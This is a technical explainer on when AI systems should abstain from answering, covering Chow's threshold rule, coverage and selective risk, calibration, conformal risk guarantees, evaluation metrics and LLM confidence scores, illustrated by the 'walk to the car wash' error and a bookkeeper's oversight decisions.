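# When AI systems should decline to answer, and how confident absurd errors affect human trust

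## Abstention, confidence and oversight

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to compose answers a piece at a time. They often produce an answer even when they lack the facts for one. A system can instead abstain, either by saying "I don't know" or by passing the question to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to 1970 and describes two benefits. The answers that remain are more often right, and people spend effort only on the cases the system passes on. The drawback is that some questions go unanswered, including some that the system would have got right. How much a system should abstain depends on its error rate and also on the people around it, because a wrong answer usually does its harm when somebody acts on it.

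In early 2026 a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though he needed to have the car with him, as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces similar replies from Gemini and DeepSeek. One reply called it "definitely faster and more convenient to walk" and listed reasons.

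Suppose a bookkeeper gets this reply from an assistant that has drafted her letters and fixed her spreadsheet formulas well all morning. She then asks it about a tax deadline, and has to decide how much the car wash reply should affect her trust in the answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every attempt. So even strong models occasionally get easy questions wrong, but these figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because the test uses only questions that at least one model had already failed.

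### Declining to answer

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and treats it as a matter of degree. A plain "I don't know" is full abstention, while a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess is partial abstention. Under the grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when models decline to answer, a reply that points out a flaw in the question also counts as abstention. A direct answer with no caveat does not, however weak its basis. Passing a case on is also a form of abstention, as when a program that reads X-rays sends an unclear image to a radiologist.

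People use "refusal" both for declining to answer for lack of knowledge and for declining because the answer could be misused. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the difference with paired requests. One asks who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist, so the model has nothing to know. Another asks for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, which the model may know how to do but declines to explain because someone could misuse the answer. Only the first request calls for abstention for lack of knowledge. More information would change the right response to a question about an obscure but real novel, but not to the request about the lock.

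Itai and his co-authors add a case closer to the novel, in which a question has more than one reading. For example, someone might ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, though more than one film has that title. A system that declines to choose between them is abstaining in the relevant sense, since any single answer has a fair chance of being wrong.

Lack of knowledge and safety policy are distinct grounds for refusal, but the model's internal mechanisms for them partly overlap. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts: one beyond the model's knowledge, one against safety policy, and a harmless, answerable twin for each. They measured how the model's internal activity shifted between each refused prompt and its twin. The directions of the two average shifts had a similarity of 0.70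 to 0.79 at the best-aligned layer, where 1 would mean identical. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Itai and colleagues tested cause and effect by adding such a shift to a model's activity while it ran. Pushing the model towards one type of abstention also changed how often it abstained for the other reasons. So training a model to decline dangerous requests more often might also change how often it abstains when it doesn't have the answer. Both teams used small open models, so it is unclear how far this holds for the largest assistants.

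### Scores, thresholds and calibration

A system needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, because abstaining at random gains nothing. The usual sign is a **confidence score**, a number attached to an answer that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. A system might attach 0.95 to its answer for the capital of France and 0.40 to its answer for the birthday of a minor poet. There are many ways to get such a score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, showed a model its own proposed answer and compared the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False".

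The system abstains when its confidence is below the **threshold**, *t*. With *t* at 0.85, it tells the user the capital but answers "I don't know" for the birthday.

**Coverage** is the share of questions a system answers, so a system that answers 700 of 1,000 questions has 70% coverage. **Selective risk** is the error rate among those answers. If 35 of the 700 are wrong, the selective risk is 5%. Neither measure means much alone, since a system can avoid every error by never answering.

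Terven's team compared two ways of deciding which of a model's answers to let through on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A filter based on the model's own score let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A separately trained selector let through answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. These figures are averages over two thresholds, and the automatic grading counts an answer as wrong unless it matches a listed one. A better score can therefore improve both coverage and selective risk, whereas moving the threshold normally improves one and worsens the other. The improvement carried over poorly to a second set of questions, where the selector still beat the filter but did worse than never answering under a scoring rule that penalises errors.

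**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of such days.

Calibration is easy to confuse with **ranking**, which is how well a score places correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Abstention depends heavily on ranking, because a threshold can only separate correct answers from wrong ones if the wrong ones score lower.

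*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) has an example of each outcome. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% about which it was most confident. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell as its confidence rose, from 85.3% on all questions to 55.1% on its most confident 30% and 11.3% on its most confident 10%. Using a threshold on DeepSeek-R1's confidence score to decide when it should abstain would discard correct answers and keep the errors.

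### Four properties of an error

"Confident nonsensical error" fairly describes the car wash reply, but the phrase combines four properties that can vary independently: how rare the error is, how confidently the system states it, how obvious it is to a person, and how much harm it does if somebody acts on it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts recur throughout their training text. If a model named a former capital once in several thousand questions and added that it was unsure, the error would be easy to miss and, in most conversations, harmless.

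The same researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong and none abstained. The answers were confident, but a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation can't tell they are wrong, they do little harm, and such inventions are not especially rare when a fact has hardly any support in the training data.

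An error can be obvious without being confident, unusual for the model, or harmful. For example, a weak model that regularly miscounts letters might reply that "banana" contains "maybe two" a's.

Serious errors are often hard to notice. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, a study of advice for people living with HIV, includes a question about taking the drug rilpivirine with antacids. The assistant Doubao gave an interval of two hours where, according to the study, clinical guidelines require four. Two hours looks reasonable, but a patient who follows that advice may get less effect from the drug. Adding "probably" to the answer would not protect a patient who followed it anyway. The study also found errors in basic instructions for taking medicines across several models, and *User Beware*, a series of cases on doses for patients with kidney impairment,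 describes models whose advice was inaccurate and inconsistent.

A **nonsensical error** is a wrong answer that an ordinary person would immediately see is absurd, like the advice to walk to the car wash. An **easy-task error** is any failure on a task that people find easy, whether or not the answer looks absurd. For example, Kelly and colleagues include a photograph of coffee mugs and ask how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The right answer is four. Answering five is an easy-task error, but it does not look absurd to anyone who cannot see the picture.

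A confidence threshold uses only the confidence score, so it does not account for how absurd or harmful an answer is. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models favoured "walk" over "drive" for a car wash 100 metres away. Six preferred "walk" under every phrasing, and their average preference ranged from about nine to one to roughly a million to one. A threshold of 0.95 would block an answer preferred nine to one, a probability of 0.9, but allow one preferred a million to one. Wu and colleagues found that models could often supply the neglected fact when asked about it outside the misleading question, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the errors.

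How obvious an error is, by contrast, affects how the person responds to it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that people easily catch obvious inventions but miss convincing ones. On that view, a plausible but wrong tax deadline endangers the bookkeeper more than the car wash error, which mainly affects her opinion of the assistant. Experiments disagree on whether an absurd error damages that opinion more than an ordinary one.

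### The overseer and two ways to fail

The **overseer** is the person who uses, checks or is responsible for a system's output, such as the bookkeeper, a nurse who reads a suggested dose, or a manager who signs a report that an assistant drafted. Experimenters more often write "operator" or "user".

Oversight can fail through **overreliance**, when people act on wrong answers, or through **disuse**, when they ignore or abandon a system that is mostly right. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, calls overreliance "misuse" and gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The review's example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers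 and so lost much of the benefit.

Both failures occur with language models. Axios cites research from March 2026 that found service workers neglected to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In the same article, Axios raises the worry that people may stop checking altogether once systems are accurate often enough, which would make the remaining errors more dangerous as they became fewer.

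*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that shows disuse of an AI adviser. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied the system's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Not every departure from the advice was a mistake, since some of the advice was poor and "mostly safe" advice can still be improved. Even so, clinicians made too little use of a good deal of sound advice.

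These figures measure what clinicians did, not how they felt about the system, and the two can differ. Lee and See distinguish **trust**, which they define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, from **reliance**, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance, but workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. After the car wash, the bookkeeper might rate her trust at two out of seven on a questionnaire and still paste the assistant's next summary into an email without reading it, because the email is due in ten minutes. A colleague might rate his trust at six and recalculate every figure, because his firm requires it. A study that collected only their ratings would misjudge how much each of them relies on the assistant.

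Lee and See also describe trust as calibrated when it matches a system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. They add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, and is roughly the equivalent, for a person's judgement, of ranking for a confidence score. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Someone whose trust is specific would take the car wash error as a warning about practical questions with an unstated requirement, but would think little worse of the assistant's spreadsheet formulas.

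**Calibrated oversight** applies this to behaviour: the overseer decides when to check an answer and when to rely on it according to how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Checking everything is rarely practical, since it can use up the hours that the assistant saved. The bookkeeper should look up the tax deadline, because it takes a minute to confirm and could be expensive to miss. She should have done so before the car wash as well. If she asks the assistant for a livelier subject line, she can read it and decide whether to use it.

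## How a threshold trades answers against errors

The bookkeeper decides what to check by weighing how likely an answer is to be wrong against how much harm a mistake would do. The people who set an assistant's threshold make a similar calculation in advance, for all users at once.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage and selective risk as averages over all the questions a system might meet. For a question *x*, let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Let the loss *ℓ*(*x*) be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

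coverage = average of *g*(*x*)

selective risk = average of *ℓ*(*x*) × *g*(*x*), divided by coverage

Developers can't list every question a system will face, so they use a test to estimate its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Selective risk excludes abstentions, so it can fall without the system answering any more questions correctly.

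### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard rule for choosing a threshold in 1970. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points. The system should answer only if this is more than the 0 points it would get for abstaining. That requires *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

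*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. If an error loses as much as a right answer earns (*L* = 1), *t* is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 when *L* = 3 and 0.9 when *L* = 9. When *p* equals *t*, answering and abstaining earn the same on average.

If errors carry no penalty, *t* is 0 and the system should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most language model tests reward guessing in this way, whereas an open rubric would state the penalty in the question.

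The points can also stand for ordinary losses, such as lost time. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a version with separate losses for a right answer, an abstention and an error. Suppose a right answer takes the bookkeeper no time, an abstention takes her ten minutes because she has to look the matter up, and a wrong answer takes her forty minutes to find and repair. Compared with an abstention, a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty, so *L* is 3 and the assistant should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If looking things up took her twenty minutes, *L* would fall to 1 and the threshold to 50%.

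*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule for a choice between two possibilities. The more likely of the two always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 or less never abstains on a yes-or-no question.

### A thousand questions

Imagine a system that receives 1,000 questions. Its accuracy is 98% on 600 questions, 90% on 200, 70% on 120 and 40% on the other 80. Its confidence score is perfectly calibrated, so it gives each answer in the first group a score of 0.98, each answer in the second 0.90, and so on. If it answers every question, it makes 12 + 20 + 36 + 48 = 116 errors.

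| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 | Score, *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 116 | 100% | 11.6% | 768 | 536 | −160 |
| 0.5 | 920 | 68 | 92% | 7.4% | 784 | 648 | 240 |
| 0.75 | 800 | 32 | 80% | 4.0% | 736 | 672 | 480 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2.0% | 576 | 552 | 480 |

At *L* = 3, the best threshold is 0.75, as Chow's formula predicts. Lowering it to 0.5 adds 84 right answers and 36 wrong ones, for a net loss of 24 points. Raising it to 0.95 removes 20 wrong answers but also 180 right ones, for a net loss of 120 points. At *L* = 9, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 score the same, because the answers given only at the lower threshold are 90% likely to be right and so earn nothing on average.

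A **risk-coverage curve** shows all of these options at once, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. In this example, the curve is flat at 2% up to 60% coverage because the system answers its safest questions first and they are all equally safe. It then climbs to 4.0% at 80% coverage and 7.4% at 92%, and ends at 11.6%, the error rate when the system answers everything.

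The curve makes the last answers look safer than they are. Between 80% and 92% coverage, selective risk rises by only 3.4 percentage points, even though 30% of the added answers are wrong, because the average also includes the 800 better answers. A developer deciding whether to lower a threshold should therefore look at the error rate of the answers that would be added, as in Chow's rule.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied whether a system can eliminate errors entirely by answering fewer questions. They considered problems in which the labels contain no mistakes and the true rule is among the candidates the system considers. Their method keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and answers only when all of those rules agree. The true rule is always one of them, so the answers are always right. With a finite number of candidates, the share of questions left unanswered shrinks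 roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many, the system may have to abstain on everything in the worst case. In the example, a threshold above 0.98 would also remove the last 12 errors, but only because the system would answer nothing.

### When the confidence scores are off

Chow's rule gives the fewest errors for a given number of abstentions, because it always withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly right, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) points out, but in practice they are estimates.

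Suppose an assistant gives a confidence score of 0.80 to two answers, one about tax and one about spreadsheets. At that score, it is right 70% of the time on tax and 90% of the time on spreadsheets. At *L* = 3 it should give only the spreadsheet answer, but any single threshold would let through both answers or neither. Separate thresholds, such as 0.85 for tax and 0.70 for spreadsheets, would let through only the spreadsheet answer.

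Fumera and his co-authors tried this on images of farmland near the English village of Feltwell, using programs that labelled each pixel as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. At every rejection rate they examined, up to 20%, a separate threshold for each label gave higher accuracy than one threshold for all. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they used for testing, which favours separate thresholds. Five thresholds can always do at least as well as one on the data used to tune them, because all five can be set to the same value. The advantage might be smaller on new images.

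Hendrickx and colleagues note that local thresholds also take more data and computation to set. As an alternative, they describe recalibrating the score so that 0.80 means the same for tax as for spreadsheets and one threshold is enough.

### Errors that cost different amounts

A single threshold fails when some errors are much worse than others, even if the system's probabilities are perfect. Suppose an answer is 97% likely to be right, a correct answer earns 1 point, and any error loses 3 points. Answering earns 0.97 − 0.03 × 3 = 0.88 points on average, so the system should answer.

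Now suppose another answer is also 97% likely to be right, but has a 2% chance of an ordinary error and a 1% chance of a severe one that loses 100 points. On average, the ordinary error takes off 0.06 points and the severe one takes off a full point. The expected score is 0.97 − 0.06 − 1.00 = −0.09, so the system should abstain. A threshold on confidence can't distinguish this answer from the first, because both have a confidence of 0.97.

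In general, a system should abstain when the expected loss of its best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the calculation. An answer's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The best answer is the one with the smallest expected loss.

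The answer with the lowest expected loss may not be the most likely one. Suppose a system estimates a 60% chance that a patient must wait two hours between two medicines, and a 40% chance that the wait must be four hours. Wrongly answering "two" has a loss of 10, because the drug may not work, while wrongly answering "four" has a loss of 1, for the inconvenience. The expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for "two" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "four". If abstaining has a loss of 1, the system should answer "four", even though "two" is more likely to be correct.

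The difference can be large over many questions. In the 1,000-question example, suppose that 60 of the 600 safest questions are about doses of medicine and that an error on any of them loses 100 points, while any other error still loses 3. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answers the dose questions along with the rest and scores about 556. If it abstains on those 60 and keeps the threshold at 0.75 for everything else, it scores about 617. If a developer instead raised the threshold for all questions to 0.99, which is the value of *t* when *L* is 100, the system would answer nothing and score 0.

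Someone has to decide how serious different errors are, but a rough division may be enough. In this example, the system only has to recognise that a question is about a dose and apply the stricter threshold. The case where a third of the possible errors are severe is harder, because the system also has to estimate which wrong answer it might be giving.

### Cost, cap or floor

Developers cannot always assign a numerical penalty to an error. Franc and colleagues mention cases in which the penalties for errors and abstentions are in different units. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting penalties for a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. A developer who can't settle on a value for *L* can set a target for risk or coverage instead.

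With a **cap on risk**, the system answers as many questions as it can while keeping selective risk at or below a chosen level. A client might require that no more than 5% of answers be wrong. With a **floor on coverage**, the system answers at least a chosen share of questions and keeps selective risk as low as it can. This suits an office whose staff can handle at most 150 of every 1,000 questions.

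Franc and his co-authors proved that the best strategy has the same form whether the developer sets a penalty for abstaining, a cap on the error rate among answers or a floor on the share of questions answered. The system ranks questions by expected loss, answers those below a cutoff and abstains on those above it. It may have to answer a random share of the questions exactly at the cutoff.

The 1,000 questions show why. With selective risk capped at 5%, the system can answer all 800 questions in its two best groups, with 32 errors. It can also answer 32 of the 120 questions on which it is right 70% of the time, chosen at random because all 120 have the same score, for a total of 832 answers and about 42 errors. If it must instead cover at least 85% of the questions, it has to answer 50 of the 120, and selective risk rises to 5.5%.

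Although the strategies share a form, they respond differently when the mix of questions changes. Suppose the system receives 600 more questions and answers them with 98% accuracy. The 5% cap now allows it to answer 104 of the 120 harder questions rather than 32. Its answers to the harder questions are no more reliable than before, but the additional correct answers offset their errors. Under Chow's rule with *L* = 3, the system abstains on all 120 in both situations, because the decision on each question depends only on that question.

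A coverage floor has the opposite weakness. If one day's questions all came from the group with 40% accuracy, a floor of 85% would still require 850 answers out of 1,000, and 510 of them would be wrong.

Chow's formula requires confidence scores that are actual probabilities. A cap or a floor requires only scores that rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct, because the developer can find the right cutoff by trying thresholds on questions with known answers.

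### Guaranteeing a cap

The worked example simply states how accurate the system is in each group. A real developer has only a sample of questions with known answers, and the system may have been lucky on them. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method allows for luck. The developer chooses a cap on the error rate, *r*\*, and an acceptable probability, δ, that the guarantee will turn out to be false. The method then works as follows:

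1. Run the trained model on *m* labelled questions that it did not see in training, and sort them by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle question as a trial threshold. Count the answers the system would give at that threshold, *a*, and the errors among them, *e*.
3. Calculate an upper bound, *b*, on the true error rate. This is the rate at which *e* or fewer errors in *a* answers would occur with a probability of only δ/*k*, where *k* is the number of thresholds the method will try.
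4. If *b* is below the cap, try a lower threshold to let in more answers. Otherwise try a higher one. Each trial halves the remaining range, so *k* is the base-2 logarithm of *m*, rounded up.
5. After *k* trials, keep the final threshold and report its bound.

In symbols, *b* solves the equation

Σ C(*a*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*a* − *j*) = δ/*k*,

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *e* and C(*a*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers out of *a*. The method divides δ by *k* because every threshold it tries is another chance to be misled by luck. With ten trials and a total allowance of 5%, each trial gets 0.5%.

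Suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled questions, the results match the worked example exactly, and the aim is to cap the error rate at 5% with 95% confidence. The middle question has a score of 0.98. At that threshold the system gives 600 answers with 12 errors, and the bound on the error rate is about 4.0%, which is under the cap. The method then tries 0.90, which gives 800 answers with 32 errors. This threshold fails because the bound is about 6.1%, even though the observed error rate is 4.0%. After ten trials the method selects 0.98, and the system answers 60% of questions.

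With 10,000 labelled questions in the same proportions, the bound for the 0.90 threshold falls to about 4.6%. That is low enough to pass, so the system can answer 80% of questions. The model is the same, so the extra coverage comes entirely from the additional labelled data.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with δ at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the classifier was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, it still answered 79% of the test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred categories, the classifier answered only 21% of the images with a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%. In every test they reported, the measured error rate was below the bound.

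The 99.9% probability applies to the choice of threshold, not to each answer. If a developer repeated the procedure with many fresh samples, at most one threshold in a thousand would have a true error rate above its bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv add that when a score ranks answers badly, the bound may be far from the cap the developer asked for.

*SIFT* (2026) applies the method to a detector that judges language models' written reasoning, and tries only thresholds from a list fixed in advance, so the candidates do not depend on the sample.

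### When new questions differ from the sample

The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, in the same proportions. Geifman and El-Yaniv met this condition by splitting each set of images at random, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. Their results are therefore little evidence of what happens when the questions change.

A change in the mix of questions can push selective risk above a cap, even if every confidence score is still correct. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.75 gives a selective risk of 4.0%. Suppose questions from the two hardest groups later replace half of the easiest ones. The system now answers 300 questions at 98% accuracy and 200 at 90%, making 26 errors in 500 answers. Selective risk rises to 5.2%, above a 5% cap.

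*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect. When the questions shifted towards harder ones, a single threshold exceeded its risk limit in 31% to 39% of trials. The researchers had first defined difficulty by the model's own score, which might itself have caused the failures, but the failures persisted when they repeated the test with difficulty ratings from a separate model. Using a separate threshold for each group of questions kept the risk at or close to the limit.

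That protection greatly reduced coverage. In one comparison from the same work, a system with a single threshold answered 85% of questions and went over the limit in 11% of trials. With a separate threshold for each combination of subject and difficulty, it never went over the limit but answered only 48%. Part of that loss came from a statistical correction for setting many thresholds at once. Without the correction, the system answered 58% and still never went over the limit, so the correction was stricter than these trials required.

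*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) also found overruns when the mix of groups changed. It traced them to the broken assumption, so a tighter formula for the bound would not have prevented them. Newer methods still depend on a similar assumption. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the questions are either drawn independently from one source or exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) does not claim that its guarantee holds if the data shift.

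Abstention can undermine a guarantee that treats a new question as interchangeable with the labelled ones. If the developer sets the threshold for answering from the labelled questions alone, the new question is no longer interchangeable with them, because it played no part in setting the threshold. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, address this problem for systems that either abstain or give a short list of possible answers. They include the new question's confidence score when calculating the threshold. They also offer a version that uses only the labelled questions, with a guarantee that holds with high probability. On two public datasets, both versions met their targets and performed almost identically.

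### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare confidence scores often don't know which threshold a user will choose, so they reduce the whole risk-coverage curve to one number. They have usually used the area under the curve (AURC), the average selective risk across all levels of coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

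The problem comes from dividing by the number of answers. Suppose a system ranks 20 answers by confidence and only the most confident is wrong. Its selective risk is 100% if it gives one answer, 50% if it gives two, 33% if it gives three, and 5% if it gives all 20. The average across all 20 cutoffs is 18%. If the only error were ranked second, the average would be 13%.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by the total number of questions instead, including those the system declines to answer. One error in 20 questions then counts as 5% at every level of coverage at which the system gives that answer. The average of this measure is the **AUGRC**, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, which they describe as the average risk of an undetected failure. In this example, the AUGRC is 5% when the error ranks first by confidence and 4.75% when it ranks second. A confident error still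 counts for more than a hesitant one, but the penalty changes evenly with the error's rank.

AURC's harsher penalty for confident errors depends only on how few answers rank above the error, not on how much harm it does. Traub's team found a case on CIFAR-10 in which AURC favoured the method with both lower accuracy and poorer ranking. The other method had made 446 errors, and a few near the top of its ranking accounted for much of its poor AURC score. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of the "confident errors" may have been labelling mistakes. A developer who wants severe errors to count for more can give them a larger loss when calculating AUGRC.

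The choice of measure affects which methods look best. In a comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence on six sets of images, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the sets.

AUGRC has limitations too. It averages over every threshold, including those nobody would use, and Traub and colleagues suggest restricting it to a relevant range when a developer knows one. It also combines accuracy with ranking. The 1,000-question system is right on 88.4% of questions, scores a right answer above a wrong one about 86% of the time, and has an AUGRC of 2.1%. A second system that is right on 90% of questions but scores a right answer above a wrong one only 80% of the time has an AUGRC of 2.3%, which is worse. Yet if an office lets its assistant answer everything, the second system will make 100 errors per 1,000 questions and the first will make 116.

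## Confidence scores and the confident errors they miss

The 1,000-question example used perfectly calibrated confidence scores. A real system has to derive its scores from the model, and every method gives high scores to some wrong answers.

### Five kinds of score

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives each label a raw score, *z*. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

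probability of label *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(*z*ₖ) over all labels *k*

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, describe the softmax response, the largest softmax probability, as a widely used confidence score. Its weakness is that softmax only compares the available labels. Given a photograph of a toaster, a program that labels images as cat or dog still has to divide 100% between those two labels, and it may give nearly all of it to one of them.

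A language model calculates a probability for each word, or part of a word, that it might write next. To score a whole answer, a developer can multiply the probabilities of its pieces, average them or take the lowest. Multiplying lowers the scores of long answers, so an answer of 20 pieces with a probability of 0.97 each scores only 0.54. Wording also affects the score. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", neither reply can score above 0.5, although both are right. But a popular misconception can score highly because the training text repeats it often.

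Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and see how often the answers agree. Self-consistency uses the share of replies that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy first groups replies that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer, and then measures how widely the replies spread across the groups:

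entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of replies in each group. With natural logarithms, five matching replies give 0, a split of four to one gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61.

Neither measure catches a mistake that the model makes every time. In the car wash tests, a model that favoured "walk" by nine to one would recommend walking in all five replies 59% of the time. At a million to one, even 500 replies would almost certainly all agree. Asking several models doesn't always help, since all four assistants in the original car wash exchange gave the same advice.

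A developer can also have the model estimate its own chance of success. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this estimate. P(True) is the probability that an answer the model has already given is correct, and Terven's team used a score of this kind. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer the question at all, estimated before it tries. P(IK) takes less compute when the system abstains, because the model never has to write the answer.

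Whatever causes a model's mistake can also affect its self-assessment. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested leading models in invented worlds with altered laws of physics, including one in which force equals mass times velocity. When the models reviewed their work, they missed their own mistakes at a consistently high rate, both when an invented law contradicted what they had learned in training and when they had miscalculated in an unfamiliar setting. Harder tasks did not give clearer signs of trouble. The errors were also fairly hard to see. In the force-equals-mass-times-velocity world, none of the models' 45 numerical predictions had the wrong direction of change, so the mistakes were in the amounts.

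The simplest confidence score to get is one the model states in its reply, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". Anyone who uses a commercial assistant can ask for it, because it requires no access to the model's internal workings. But the model generates this statement in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that answers marked "90% sure" are right nine times out of ten. The three chatbots that invented meanings for "PGGB" expressed no doubt. Round numbers also leave many answers with the same score, which a threshold can't separate. If a model attaches "90%" to 400 answers, a threshold has to let through all 400 or none, unless the system picks among them at random.

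The last kind of score comes from a separate judge trained on examples of the model's right and wrong answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained a small network to predict an image classifier's errors from the classifier's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, the easy set with ten categories, the judge detected little that the softmax response had missed. It detected much more on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, so the classifier's internal activity contained signs of error that its confidence score did not reflect.

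However, a judge can only learn the warning signs that appear in its examples. If the examples contain no tax questions, it may have no basis for flagging a wrong answer about tax. It also learns to mark wrong answers as correct when the answer key makes the same mistake. The selector that Terven's team trained also lost much of its advantage on a second set of questions.

Yang and colleagues tested how well several of these methods predict whether a small open model, Qwen3-4B, can solve a maths question. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the questions the model can solve and those it can't. The lowest word probability in one answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. Untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57. A version of the model trained to predict its own success, with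 rewards for correct predictions, scored 0.80 without writing out an answer first.

These scores are close together, and they measure something slightly different from what is needed to set a threshold. Yang's team counted a maths question as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded, so a method could get full marks on a question even if the model's first answer was wrong.

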